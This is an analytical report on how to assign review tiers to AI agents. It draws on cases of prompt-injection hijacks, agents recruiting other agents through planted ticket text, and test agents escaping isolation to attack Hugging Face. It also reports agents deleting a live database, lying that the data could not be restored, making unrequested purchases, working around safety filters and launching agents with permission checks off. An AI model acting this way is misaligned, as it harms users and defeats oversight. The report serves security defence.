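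Safeguards did less in other settings. VentureBeat reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded in a coding test, but that attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In the harder of the September coding tests, probes reduced the attack success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% for Opus 5, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was almost five times as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 without probes, but only slightly more vulnerable with them.

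One safeguard even made hijacks more likely. When Fable 5.1 receives a request that looks like a cyberattack, a classifier can pass it to the older Opus 4.8. In the harder coding test, it passed on about 64% of requests, and Anthropic found that every successful attack on Fable 5.1 had actually hijacked Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier doesn't divide requests at random, so the ones it passed on may have contained the more dangerous attacks. But a reviewer who assigned a tier based on Fable 5.1's capability would have assessed the wrong model for most requests in that test.

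### Differences in chance and in damage

The competition's 17-fold spread is large enough to matter when a company chooses a model. Whether it should affect an agent's tier depends on how it compares with differences in the damage hijacks cause. Suppose one agent reads public web pages and writes summaries, and a hijack costs $100 because someone has to redo the work. Another agent can pay invoices, and a hijack costs $100,000. Suppose also that the summariser runs on the most vulnerable model in the competition and the payment agent runs on the most robust.

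| Agent | Chance of a hijack per attempt | Damage | Expected loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads public pages | 8.5% | $100 | $8.50 |
| Pays invoices | 0.5% | $100,000 | $500 |

The payment agent is still about 59 times as risky, even though the comparison assigns it the most favourable model. The dollar amounts are invented, and a company whose payment agent can spend at most $1,000 would have an expected loss of $5 per attempt, less than for the summariser. But that lower figure would come from a limit on the agent's access, which the company could set without knowing anything about the model.

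Safeguards are a more serious challenge to tiering by access alone. If a payment agent's safeguards worked as well as auto mode did for Opus 4.8, they would cut the chance of a hijack 400-fold, which would offset much of a 1,000-fold difference in damage. A tier based only on permissions would then rank the agent too high. But it is hard to know whether the protection will last. A spending limit enforced by the bank works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a classifier may miss them. A company could reasonably relax some checks on an agent that has done well in tests with its actual model, tools and safeguards, as long as it repeats the tests when any of these change or when better attacks appear.

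## Agents that used or gained more access than their task needed

An agent can do damage with access it never needed, even if nobody hijacks it. Reports of agents overstepping their tasks often group together three situations that need different remedies. An organisation may grant an agent too much access from the start. Someone without authority may trick an agent into using its legitimate authority for them. Or an agent with little access may get an agent with more access to act for it.

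### Accidents without an attacker

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that during a code freeze, when nobody should change a live system, the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. By SaaStr's own account, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. Lemkin's team had also assumed that test versions of the app used a separate database, but there was only one.

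The freeze existed only as instructions to the model, and SaaStr found no way to enforce it on Replit's platform. An agent with better judgement would have left the database alone, as most employees would after eleven warnings. Narrower permissions would have been a more reliable safeguard, because the agent didn't need to change live data to build and test the app. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

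The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. He recovered it anyway, but a more trusting user might have given up. Limits on what the agent could delete would not have prevented this false answer. As part of its remedy, Replit gave the agent access to the company's documentation on backups. Tiers based on the number of permissions would treat this added access as an increase in risk, although it probably made the agent safer.

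According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. But if the agent deletes a table from the test database, Replit makes the same change to the live one when the user next publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so a reviewer should record this as indirect access that requires approval. Some older apps also shared a database with copies that users had made of them, until Replit shut down the shared databases in June 2026.

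In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator found some for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to another site and bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees and a tip, although Fowler had not asked it to buy anything. Operator needed his grocery delivery logins to compare prices, and those logins also let it use the credit cards he had saved there.

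OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before buying, but this safeguard worked only if the model asked. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, in a test of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. If that rate applied independently to each purchase, ten purchases would have about a 57% chance of including at least one unconfirmed purchase (1 − 0.92¹⁰). On some sensitive sites, such as email services, Operator also paused automatically whenever the user stopped watching. Fowler had walked away from his computer before the purchase, so the same pause on shopping sites might have prevented it.

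Operator did not need a saved card to look up prices, and it could not have made the purchase from an account without one. A user who does want it to buy groceries, though, has to give it some way to pay. A spending limit would then cap the loss but would not make Operator better at choosing which eggs to buy.

Many other mistakes involve permissions that the task needs. When OpenAI tested the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, it made 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse, while the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. An agent needs the permissions that make these errors possible to send email or set reminders at all, so preventing the errors requires better judgement or a check on each action. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

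In 2026, Anthropic described a near-miss in which its coding agent queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs. This case could belong to either group. If the agent's task was to manage those jobs, it needed the power to stop them, and only better judgement or a check on its commands could have helped. If not, narrower credentials would have made the commands fail. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, they exploited weaknesses in their test environment, including a previously unknown software flaw, according to Scientific American, so credentials were not the main problem.

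### The confused deputy

An agent whose access exactly fits its job can also do harm if somebody else directs that access. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the problem with what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory.

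A compiler let users name a file in which it would save debugging information, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records, even though the user did not have that permission.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both its user and the company and had no way to keep the two apart. The code that saved the debugging information was correct when the programmers wrote it, but it became unsafe when the company later gave the compiler permission to write in its directory. To foresee the problem, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. An agent that has passed all its tests can also become unsafe when it is given a new permission.

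Tymshare's first remedy was to let the compiler state whose authority it was using each time it opened a file. This became unwieldy, because some programs needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy preferred a system in which anyone who names a file must also hand over a key that permits its use. A user without a key to the billing file has nothing to hand over, so the compiler cannot write there on that user's behalf. (Hardy's word for such a key is "capability", which has nothing to do with how capable an AI model is.)

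An agent built on a language model is in much the same position as the compiler, since it holds its owner's authority and acts on text from other people. David C considers it a harder case because language models are, in his words, "inherently confusable". Tymshare's programmers could separate the two kinds of authority because they knew which code saved the statistics and which saved the user's output. A language model has no such separation, so it cannot reliably distinguish whose request an action serves. David C therefore wants ordinary software with fixed rules to limit what the agent can do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

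He also recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the owner of Agent A, the inbox assistant, has no right to read the owner's other messages, so under this rule A could not read them either while handling that email. This would prevent the theft of the mailbox, but A could no longer use earlier correspondence to draft a reply. The restriction would also have to last as long as the stranger's email remained in the text the model reads.

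Shi and colleagues propose a more gradual version, in which the system compares how far it can trust the agent at that moment with how destructive the next action could be:

safety margin = (trust in what the agent has read × trust in its plan) ÷ risk of the action.

The system runs an action automatically if the margin is large, requires a person's approval if it is moderate, and blocks the action if it is small. Suppose trust in what the agent has read falls from 0.9 to 0.3 after it opens an unfamiliar web page. The margin for every action then falls by two thirds, and a payment that would have gone through a minute earlier may need approval. Trust is hard to measure, since a skilled attacker will write text that seems trustworthy.

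### Agents that recruit other agents

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run help desks and handle other internal requests. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the security company AppOmni had found a weakness in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. An agent with a harmless task could read planted instructions and recruit a more powerful agent to carry them out.

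In the test AppOmni describes, the attacker had an account that could file help-desk tickets but not read anyone else's. An administrator then used an agent whose job was to read and categorise tickets. Text in the attacker's ticket led this agent to call a second one, which could change records. The second agent copied the contents of another person's ticket into the attacker's, where the attacker could read them. In further tests, the agents gave a malicious user administrator rights or emailed records to an outside address. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

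Both agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task, so this was also a confused deputy problem. The ticket agent had the administrator's permission to change records but no tool for doing it, and the second agent supplied the tool. A reviewer who looked only at the ticket agent's tools would have concluded that it could only read tickets. Tiering by task breadth would also have put it in the lowest tier, because its task is about as narrow as an agent's task can be.

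ServiceNow's default settings connected the agents. ServiceNow automatically grouped agents deployed to the same chat channel into a team and made each newly published agent discoverable by the others. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the system worked as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks. AppOmni advises customers to put agents with different tasks into separate teams and to require a person's approval before a powerful tool runs. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, but its two main recommendations only involve changing ServiceNow's settings.

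Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose a different remedy, which would leave the agents connected. An agent that hands over part of a task would pass on only the access that part requires. If Now Assist had worked this way, starting from the access the ticket agent's job required, the second agent could have read the ticket but not changed any records. Tomašev and colleagues would also restrict which permissions each agent may pass on, and cancel access along the whole chain of agents when monitoring detects suspicious behaviour in one of them.

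### A login flaw that an agent made worse

AppOmni reported a more serious problem to ServiceNow in October 2025, and the details became public in January 2026 under the name BodySnatcher. AppOmni traces it to two ordinary faults in the way outside software logged in to ServiceNow. Every customer's system used the same secret key, and anyone with that key could pose as a user by giving the user's email address, without a password or a second proof of identity.

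AppOmni thinks these faults would have been fairly minor by themselves. An outsider could have sent messages to support staff in an employee's name, but could not have seen the replies. But ServiceNow had also given its customers a ready-made agent that could create records of any kind, including user accounts. An outsider posing as an administrator could instruct this agent to create a new account with full administrator rights, and then log in to it.

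MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and classifies it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". The entry includes an assessment dated 14 January 2026 that lists no exploitation. ServiceNow had fixed the flaw within a week of AppOmni's report by replacing the keys and removing the agent.

The two ServiceNow cases involve several distinct weaknesses, few of which have much to do with AI.

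| Weakness | Where it lay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The same secret key for every customer | Login software | New keys |
| An email address was enough to pose as a user | Login software | A second proof of identity |
| A ready-made agent could create any record | The agent's permissions | Removing the agent |
| Agents could find and call one another | Default settings | Separate teams |
| An agent followed instructions in a ticket | The language model | No complete fix; approval for powerful actions |

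In BodySnatcher, the agent correctly carried out what appeared to be an administrator's request. A more capable model, or one that resisted every prompt injection, would have done the same, so testing the model would have missed the problem. A conventional security review of the login software might have found it. When an agent has powerful access, verification should include the software that identifies who is giving the agent instructions.

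A review by access would at least have drawn attention to the right agent, because the power to create any record is an obvious reason for a high tier. But the reviewer would have had to know the agent was available. AppOmni found that an active agent could run even if the customer had never deployed it to a chat channel, so an inventory of only the agents employees use would have left it out. AppOmni recommends removing agents that nobody needs, and ServiceNow has a tool that flags those unused for more than 90 days.

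### Tiers for connected agents

The ticket agent belongs in the same tier as the agent it could recruit. More generally, a reviewer should count

effective access = the agent's own access + the effective access of every agent it can call.

Because of the second term, the reviewer has to follow the whole chain of agents. If a ticket agent can call a scheduling agent, which can call a payment agent, then a stranger who files a ticket may be able to trigger a payment. The payment agent should also get the checks suited to an agent that reads text from outside the company, even if it never reads such text directly, because strangers' text can reach it through the ticket agent.

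Even if the second agent's refusals make the chain less dangerous than the sum suggests, the connection can still account for most of the expected loss. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of hijacking the ticket agent, which could cause $100 of damage through its own access. Suppose also that the record-changing agent would comply with only 10% of malicious requests, but could then cause $1 million of damage. The expected loss is $1 from the ticket agent's own access and $1,000 from the connection (0.01 × 0.1 × $1 million). These losses would be equal only if the second agent refused all but about one malicious request in 10,000.

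A more practical objection is that the rule would put nearly every connected agent in the top tier. For example, a team might have nine ServiceNow agents that can only read tickets and a tenth that can change any record. If they can all call one another, all ten go into the top tier, so the tiers no longer distinguish between them. Tiering by the model's generality had the same defect.

The organisation can remove a connection between agents, but it can't reduce a model's generality without replacing the model. If it moves the tenth agent to a team of its own, the other nine can drop to a lower tier that same day, provided that no other route links them. Cutting the connection may well take less work than testing nine more agents thoroughly.

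Cutting the connection between agents would stop them from calling each other to finish tasks that they cannot complete alone. The organisation could instead narrow the connection. Ordinary software could let the other agents send the powerful agent only one kind of request, such as closing a ticket with a given number, and reject everything else. A hijacked ticket agent could then close tickets but could not copy them or create accounts, and the reviewer would count only the power to close tickets as an addition to its access. Requiring a person to approve each request is a weaker substitute, because people often approve requests without reading them closely.

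Separate teams also leave other links in place, such as shared folders, where one agent can plant an instruction that another reads later. Stix and colleagues recommend working through possible threats and staging attacks to check how failures could cascade through connected systems, including those without AI.

Connections to another company's agents are harder to assess. Tomašev and colleagues consider a chain in which one agent delegates work to a second, which delegates it to a third. Because the first has no direct agreement with the third and cannot inspect its work, they want the second agent to check that work and pass on signed proof that it did. The first company would still not know from this proof what else the third agent could have accessed. An organisation that cannot find this out has reason to choose a higher tier or to restrict what it sends down the chain.

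A lower tier is justified only while the separation lasts. ServiceNow makes new agents discoverable by default, so adding one powerful agent to the ticket readers' team would put all nine readers back in the top tier, even though nobody had changed their settings. The organisation therefore has to recheck every agent's connections whenever it publishes a new one.

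## Harm that permissions do not limit

The case for tiering by access depends on the assumption that an agent can do harm only through the actions open to it. Agent C, the frontier model in a chat window, has no tools, so reviewers of its permissions would find nothing to restrict, but its answers can still change what people believe or help someone who intends harm. The assumption can also fail for an agent with tools if the agent is skilled enough to get past the limits on them.

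### Help with weapons

Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic had already found this judgement much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It wrote that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

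Neither threshold mentions tools, because the person asking would supply the laboratory and materials. If tiers were based on access, C would therefore be in the lowest one, even if its answers could contribute to a great many deaths.

This kind of capability is harder to establish than access. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the CB-2 decision, describes both automated tests and evaluations run by people, and notes how much the decision depends on the latter. A company that only uses the model could hardly repeat that work, but it can check whether an agent has an email account.

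The company may not need to repeat the developer's weapons testing, though. Suppose it gives C to 500 of its engineers. If they could get the same answers from the public version at home, the company's decision adds almost nothing to the danger. The developer, by contrast, decides whether millions of strangers can get those answers. Weapons thresholds are therefore a good basis for deciding how to release a model, but they are poorly suited to ranking the agents inside a company that uses it. The exception is a company that offers the model to the public with weaker safeguards than the developer's, because it is also making a release decision.

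### One model under two names

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model and differ only in their safeguards and in who may use them. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos for people and organisations it has vetted. A biologist, for example, applies through a life sciences programme.

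The arrangement began in June 2026 with the previous version. In its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said it expected Fable to pass questions to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and accepted that this would sometimes affect harmless requests. Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In November, it kept the arrangement for version 5.2 and expanded the programmes through which organisations can apply.

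Grading the underlying model's capability would put Fable and Mythos in the same tier. Anthropic instead treats them differently depending on who is asking and about what. This resembles a permission, although it applies to a user and a topic rather than to a tool. Supporters of tiering by access could count such restrictions as part of a system's access, and C would then get a higher tier if anyone could ask it anything. But they would first have to know which topics are dangerous for this model. A model that knows little biology doesn't need restrictions on biology questions, so the permission depends on a capability test.

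Restricting topics is also less dependable than withholding a tool. A model without an email account cannot send email, but a filter has to judge from the text whether a question about a virus comes from a student or from someone planning an attack. Anthropic has not found a critical jailbreak (a severe and practical way around the safeguards) for Fable 5.1, but it still blocks some harmless requests to keep a margin of safety in cybersecurity.

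### Persuasion by text alone

C could also do harm by changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared their change in agreement with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

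The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than that. Members of the public, with no preparation, moved it by 4.7 points. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

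The AI's advantage came largely from volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters, who were the best human group and had by then practised against it. Ordinary software can enforce such a limit. However, the limited AI was still about as persuasive as the debaters, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. The limit would also frustrate anyone who wanted a long answer to a harmless question.

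These results show that a system can influence people through only a chat window, but they support tiering by capability less strongly. The main comparisons were between AI and people, not between stronger and weaker models, so they don't establish that persuasiveness rises with general ability. A person's view of a policy may also be easier to change than their willingness to do something dangerous.

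Anthropic's manipulation test shows how hard it is to set a threshold for manipulation. Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards run simulated influence campaigns, and the score fell within the range for its second tier of harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive, because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and the targets were simulated people. An organisation that used this score to set a tier would have to decide how to treat a result that the developer considers inconclusive.

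### Agents that got past their limits

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. Most of the agents were also meant to work alone. The agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

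In the Hugging Face incident, a list of the agents' permissions would have badly misled a reviewer. It would have included neither internet access nor contact between agents, so the reviewer might reasonably have concluded that the worst outcome was a spoiled test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the isolation, but the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws. They also pooled their discoveries, so an assessment of what one agent could do alone would have underestimated what they could do together.

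The agents' actions can be described in terms of access, since they fall within the agents' reachable capabilities, which include whatever a system could do with access it is able to obtain. But a weaker model with the same settings would have stayed within the access it was given, and nobody can work out what access an agent is able to obtain without knowing how skilled it is.

The attack depended on more than the agents' skill, and some agents refused to take part. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, and many of the agents were working on tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure in such a test, and found that adding the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. OpenAI's current monitoring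 would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since changed its rules for internal research. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained with reinforcement learning or evaluated using tools. For its stronger Astra models, the requirement also covers all other uses with tools. These rules set the level of monitoring by capability, but they apply only to models that have tools.

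Milder cases also occur in ordinary work. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. At that rate, a company whose agents produce a million outputs a month could see up to 100 such cases a month.

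### A network built to resist attack

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has used simulated company networks to measure how quickly models are getting better at getting past defences. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended simulated network from start to finish. The institute reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

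The institute then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Earlier networks contained a weakness for the model to find, but this one had none that its builders knew of. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

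| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours. The institute still thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can receive that rating by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

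Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. On easy challenges, Astra's success rate was 63% and Sol's was 14%. On hard ones, the rates were 39% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group, "Elite". A boundary that usually stops Sol may therefore not stop Astra, although a strong enough boundary can contain both.

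This is the best evidence for including capability in an agent's tier. For harm outside an agent's limits,

expected harm = chance that it tries to get past them × chance that it succeeds × damage beyond them.

Suppose two agents have identical permissions, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to break out in a given month, and a break-out would cost $10 million. If the weaker agent would succeed once in 1,000 attempts, its expected loss is $10 a month. If the stronger one would succeed half the time, its expected loss is $5,000 a month. Both agents would be in the same tier if tiers were based on listed permissions.

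The stronger agent might also try less often. In the example above, the two agents would be equally risky if the stronger one tried 500 times less often. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an OpenAI test of whether models exceed their assigned scope when a task is very difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48.2% of the time without the safeguards of the public product, and Astra never did. But Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent testers did observe Astra exceeding its scope. An attacker who hijacks an agent can also make it attempt things it wouldn't attempt on its own.

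The relevant skill is hacking, not generality. Sol and Astra are both general-purpose models, and a grade for breadth would probably not separate them.

### Access that grows

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose a framework that manages affordances and permissions rather than capability, but they acknowledge that access may not stay limited, because future systems might persuade people to grant more access or get around restrictions themselves. They also expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use more capable systems in higher-stakes settings and to give them wider access there.

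They call the possible result a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims its developers didn't intend, or an ordinary malfunction, so they think solving alignment would not remove the danger. They argue from theory and give no probabilities.

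Commercial pressure is the easier of the two problems for an organisation that tiers agents by access, because the organisation can raise an agent's tier with each new connection. The pressure leaves fewer agents in low tiers, but it doesn't make access the wrong measure.

Persuasion is a harder case, because access-based tiers often count a person's approval as a restriction, and an agent that writes its own request for approval can argue for what it wants. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that AI systems with their own aims could sway the people who audit them, although their experiments did not test this. One precaution is to have ordinary software write the approval prompt, stating only what the action would do, so that the person never reads the agent's case for it. This might remove the advantage the AI gained from writing so much, but it would not help a person who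 has stopped reading prompts.

### Checking the gate instead of the agent

Supporters of tiering by access have a good reply to the break-ins, which is that an organisation can verify whatever enforces an agent's limits as well as the agent. A large language model has billions of weights that nobody can read like a program, and its developer replaces it every few months. The code that allows or blocks a tool call can be short, and it can stay the same when the model changes.

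James P. Anderson set out this idea in 1972 in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, which wanted to let people with different security clearances share one computer. He proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that stands between programs and everything they might use. When a program asks to open a file, for example, the monitor checks whether the program's user may open it and allows or refuses the request. Anderson required that no program be able to tamper with the monitor, that every request pass through it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

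For an agent, the requests are tool calls. If Agent A, the inbox assistant, tries to send a message to a stranger, the monitor compares the address with a list and blocks the call, whether A made a mistake, obeyed an attacker or reasoned its way to a bad plan. The organisation can check the monitor once and use it for every agent.

Current systems fall well short of Anderson's conditions. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, 12 enforce their rules deterministically, so that the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. Three of those 12 do so by asking the user to decide. Several others rely on a language model to judge requests or write the enforcement code, and an attacker may be able to mislead that model too. Two systems come with a formal analysis of their design, but not of the finished code.

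Six of the systems in the review do not define an adversary. Most of the others guard against an agent that makes mistakes or obeys injected instructions. The review has no category for an agent that tries to break the enforcement code, a possibility that designers should consider after July 2026.

A proof that the enforcement code has no flaws of a certain kind would be valuable because no agent, however capable, could exploit a flaw of that kind. Testing shows only that past attackers failed to find a flaw, and a better attacker may find one.

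But a proof about the gate does not cover the operating system, network and other services around it, and an agent that takes over one of these may be able to bypass the gate. OpenAI's agents escaped through a supporting service that they had legitimate reasons to use, rather than by getting a forbidden request past a permission check. Anderson's second condition, that every request must pass through the monitor, is the hardest to meet in a modern company, where hundreds of programs have their own credentials.

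No company can prove its whole network safe, so it has to test the parts it can't prove safe. Zero Energy withstood every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. A company with a similar network might have concluded that its boundary was sound, but it would have been wrong once it moved its agents to GPT-6 Astra, even though its permissions and enforcement code hadn't changed. Companies should therefore repeat the boundary test whenever they adopt a model that is better at hacking, using an attacker at least as skilled as the new model. Until the boundary passes, the agent's tier should reflect what the agent could reach from inside the network, not only what its settings allow.

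The reply also does not apply to Agent C, which only answers questions and so makes no tool calls for a monitor to check. A filter can check its answers instead, but it has to judge what a text means, and nobody can write that judgement as a short list of rules.

For agents that do ordinary work, a company can also choose a model that is less skilled at hacking. A does not need to be able to attack a network. But the cheaper models in a family, which are probably worse at hacking, have often been easier to hijack. A capable model that refuses hacking requests, as Fable does, may be a better choice for A, provided that its safeguards also apply when it works as an agent inside the company's own systems.

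## How security and safety engineering sets levels of scrutiny

Engineers who build aircraft, chemical plants and government computer systems have had to ration their checks for decades. They decide how strict to be mostly by how much harm a failure would do. They consider the system's complexity later, when they decide how to carry out the checks.

### Aircraft software

DO-178C, the industry standard for software on aircraft, has five levels. Before developers apply it, engineers assess the whole system and work out what would happen if each function failed. The worst effect determines the level. According to *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, the effects range from "Catastrophic", which could involve multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft, to "No Effect" on safety.

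| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

The counts come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. Each objective is something the developer has to demonstrate, for example that the tests cover the software's requirements. The largest increase is from 26 objectives for minor failures to 62 for major ones, and catastrophic failures require only nine more than major ones. At the higher levels, someone independent of the developer also has to verify more of the work.

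The level depends on what the software does in a particular aircraft, so the same code can need different levels in different places. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers reuse. If a manufacturer moves approved software to a function with a higher level, the developer has to bring the software up to that level, even if the function needs no new code. By the same logic, a company that has verified a model for drafting memos would have to verify it again before letting it make payments.

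### Industrial plants

IEC 61508, first published in 1998, covers electronic systems that step in when equipment becomes dangerous. One example is a sensor, a controller and a valve that together shut off a vessel when the pressure gets too high. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, explains that each such protective function gets its own safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Engineers estimate how often the danger would arise and how bad the result would be, and compare this with the risk they are willing to accept. The gap between the two is the risk reduction they need:

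required risk reduction = how often the danger arises ÷ how often the accident is acceptable.

The protective function is then allowed to fail, on average, in at most one out of every N cases where it has to act, where N is the required risk reduction factor. Each level covers a tenfold range. For functions that have to act at least once a year or that run continuously, the standard uses failures per hour instead.

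| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose a company expects its payment agent to attempt a ruinous payment once every two years, and will accept one going through every 1,000 years. It needs a 500-fold reduction, so whatever blocks such payments may fail at most once in 500 attempts, a failure rate in the SIL 2 band.

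By this standard, approval prompts are very weak protection. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, 86.4% of testers failed to refuse a plainly dangerous command, while even SIL 1 allows a failure rate of at most 10%. OpenAI's Operator failed to ask for confirmation in 8% of the cases that needed it, which would just fit the SIL 1 band, but only if the user always answered correctly when asked. A low failure rate would also not be enough for a SIL. Lundteigen points out that calculated failure rates leave out some kinds of fault and depend on uncertain data, so each level also has requirements for design, documentation and testing.

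Unlike the levels for aircraft software, a SIL depends on how often the danger arises as well as how much damage it could do. That makes the method harder to apply to agents, because nobody has reliable figures for how often attackers will try to hijack a given agent or how often it will make a ruinous mistake.

### Government systems and Agent A

US federal agencies rate their computer systems under two standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), FIPS 199 and FIPS 200. FIPS 199, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), requires separate ratings for the harm from a loss of confidentiality (someone reads what they shouldn't), integrity (someone alters or destroys information) and availability (people can't use the information when they need it). The impact is low if the harm would be "limited", moderate if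 "serious", and high if "severe or catastrophic".

*Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*, a bulletin by Radack (2004), makes these words more concrete. Minor financial loss counts as low impact. Significant financial loss, or significant harm to people short of death or life-threatening injury, counts as moderate. Major financial loss, loss of life, or the organisation's inability to perform one of its main functions counts as high.

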